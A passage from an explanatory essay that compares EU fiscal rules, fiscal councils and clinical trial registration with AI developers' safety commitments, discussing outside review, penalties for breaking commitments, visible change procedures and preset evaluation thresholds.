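The new rule is stricter for a country with debt just above 60% of GDP but more than four times easier for Greece. It may be an honest correction, since few governments could cut their debt by four points a year for long. But a heavily indebted country that cut its debt by two points every year would go from noncompliant to compliant in 2025 without doing anything differently. The Board publishes both definitions, so readers can tell whether a country's compliance changed because of the new rule or because of its behavior.

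Governments that often break a rule may still borrow less than they would without it. Alonso and colleagues found that advanced economies with stronger deficit rules tend to exceed their limits by less, but that may be because cautious governments are more willing to adopt strong rules. López-Villavicencio (2024) used statistical methods meant to address this problem, found a benefit only from complying with the budget balance rule, and concluded that strong rules are not necessary for better fiscal discipline.

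### Whether fiscal councils help

A fiscal council is a nonpartisan public body that assesses a government's budget plans and forecasts. By the end of 2024 there were 54, more than twice as many as in 2010, though fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules had one. Councils can embarrass a government by publicly exposing flaws in its figures, but most can't punish it.

A budget plan can comply with the European deficit limit of 3% of GDP only because its growth forecast is too high. Suppose a government plans a deficit of 2.8% of GDP and assumes that the economy will grow by 2%. If growth turns out to be only 1%, and this costs the budget half a percent of GDP, the deficit will be about 3.3%, which breaks the limit. A fiscal council can challenge the growth forecast before parliament approves the budget.

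Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found tentative evidence that countries with a fiscal council forecast more accurately and comply better with their fiscal rules. They note that the effect of councils is hard to measure because many were new and they differ widely. Governments that already take deficits seriously may also be more likely to create a council. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions* calls for more data-driven research on compliance and the effectiveness of councils. The evidence on forecasts is easier to trust than the evidence on compliance, because a council can influence a forecast directly, while compliance also depends on recessions, elections and parliament.

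### Wording, checks, costs and visible changes

Precise wording makes a breach hard to deny. In 2003 nobody could seriously claim that France and Germany were within the limit, so the ministers had to argue about the response instead. The wording didn't make them act, but it allowed everyone to see that they hadn't. Disputes are much harder to settle under the pact's structural balance rule, because nobody can observe what a budget would look like in normal economic conditions, and Alonso and colleagues report that there is no universally accepted way to calculate it.

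An outside checker needs access to the record, time to study it, and somebody who has to respond. Goldacre and colleagues had access and time, but the journals were free to ignore them. The reviewers in Jones and colleagues' experiment had the record but no particular duty to use it. The reviewers in the discrepancy pilot had all three, although on a very small scale. Outside reviews of AI models may likewise do little if the company is free to ignore the criticism.

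Both fields have had trouble penalizing departures from commitments. Journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, they published 21% of manuscripts on unregistered trials, compared with 47% of those on trials registered in advance, though the unregistered trials may have been worse in other ways. Such refusals come quickly and don't require a vote by the researcher's peers. But researchers who register an outcome and then switch it face hardly any penalty. EU rules allow a large penalty, but the people who apply it have strong reasons not to. A heavy penalty can also lead people to abandon a commitment before the penalty applies, as when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

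A visible procedure for changing a commitment doesn't prevent anyone from loosening it. EU governments have to amend the Stability and Growth Pact through public legislation, so outsiders could see and criticize the reforms of 2005 and 2024. Trial registers keep old versions of each entry, but hardly anyone reads them, and the articles reporting the trials seldom mention the changes. A dated history of changes is therefore much more useful if whoever makes a change must also announce and explain it to the people who rely on the commitment.

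### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Heart researchers have run many similar trials and largely agree on how to record a heart attack or a death, so they usually have good measures available from the start. AI developers write thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown. They may discover only later that their test was too easy or measured the wrong thing, so they will more often have honest reasons to revise. A changed AI threshold is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than a primary outcome changed after heart researchers have seen the data.

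Researchers whose treatment fails may lose a prestigious publication, while an AI company that stops training may lose its place in the market. If researchers often depart from their plans with less at stake, AI companies probably face a stronger temptation to depart from theirs. However, the EU has to enforce its deficit limit against governments that help run the EU, whereas an AI company has no vote on whether a regulator fines it. A law could therefore impose penalties on a company that EU finance ministers would not impose on France.

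Despite these differences, one part of trial registration carries over well. Before testing a model, a developer could publish which test will decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, how many attempts the model gets and what score is required. It can do this even for a new ability, because it has to choose some test before it has results. Anthropic's staff survey on automated research lacked a preset cutoff. A developer could still add tests or change the required score afterward, as long as it reported the original result and labeled the rest as additions.
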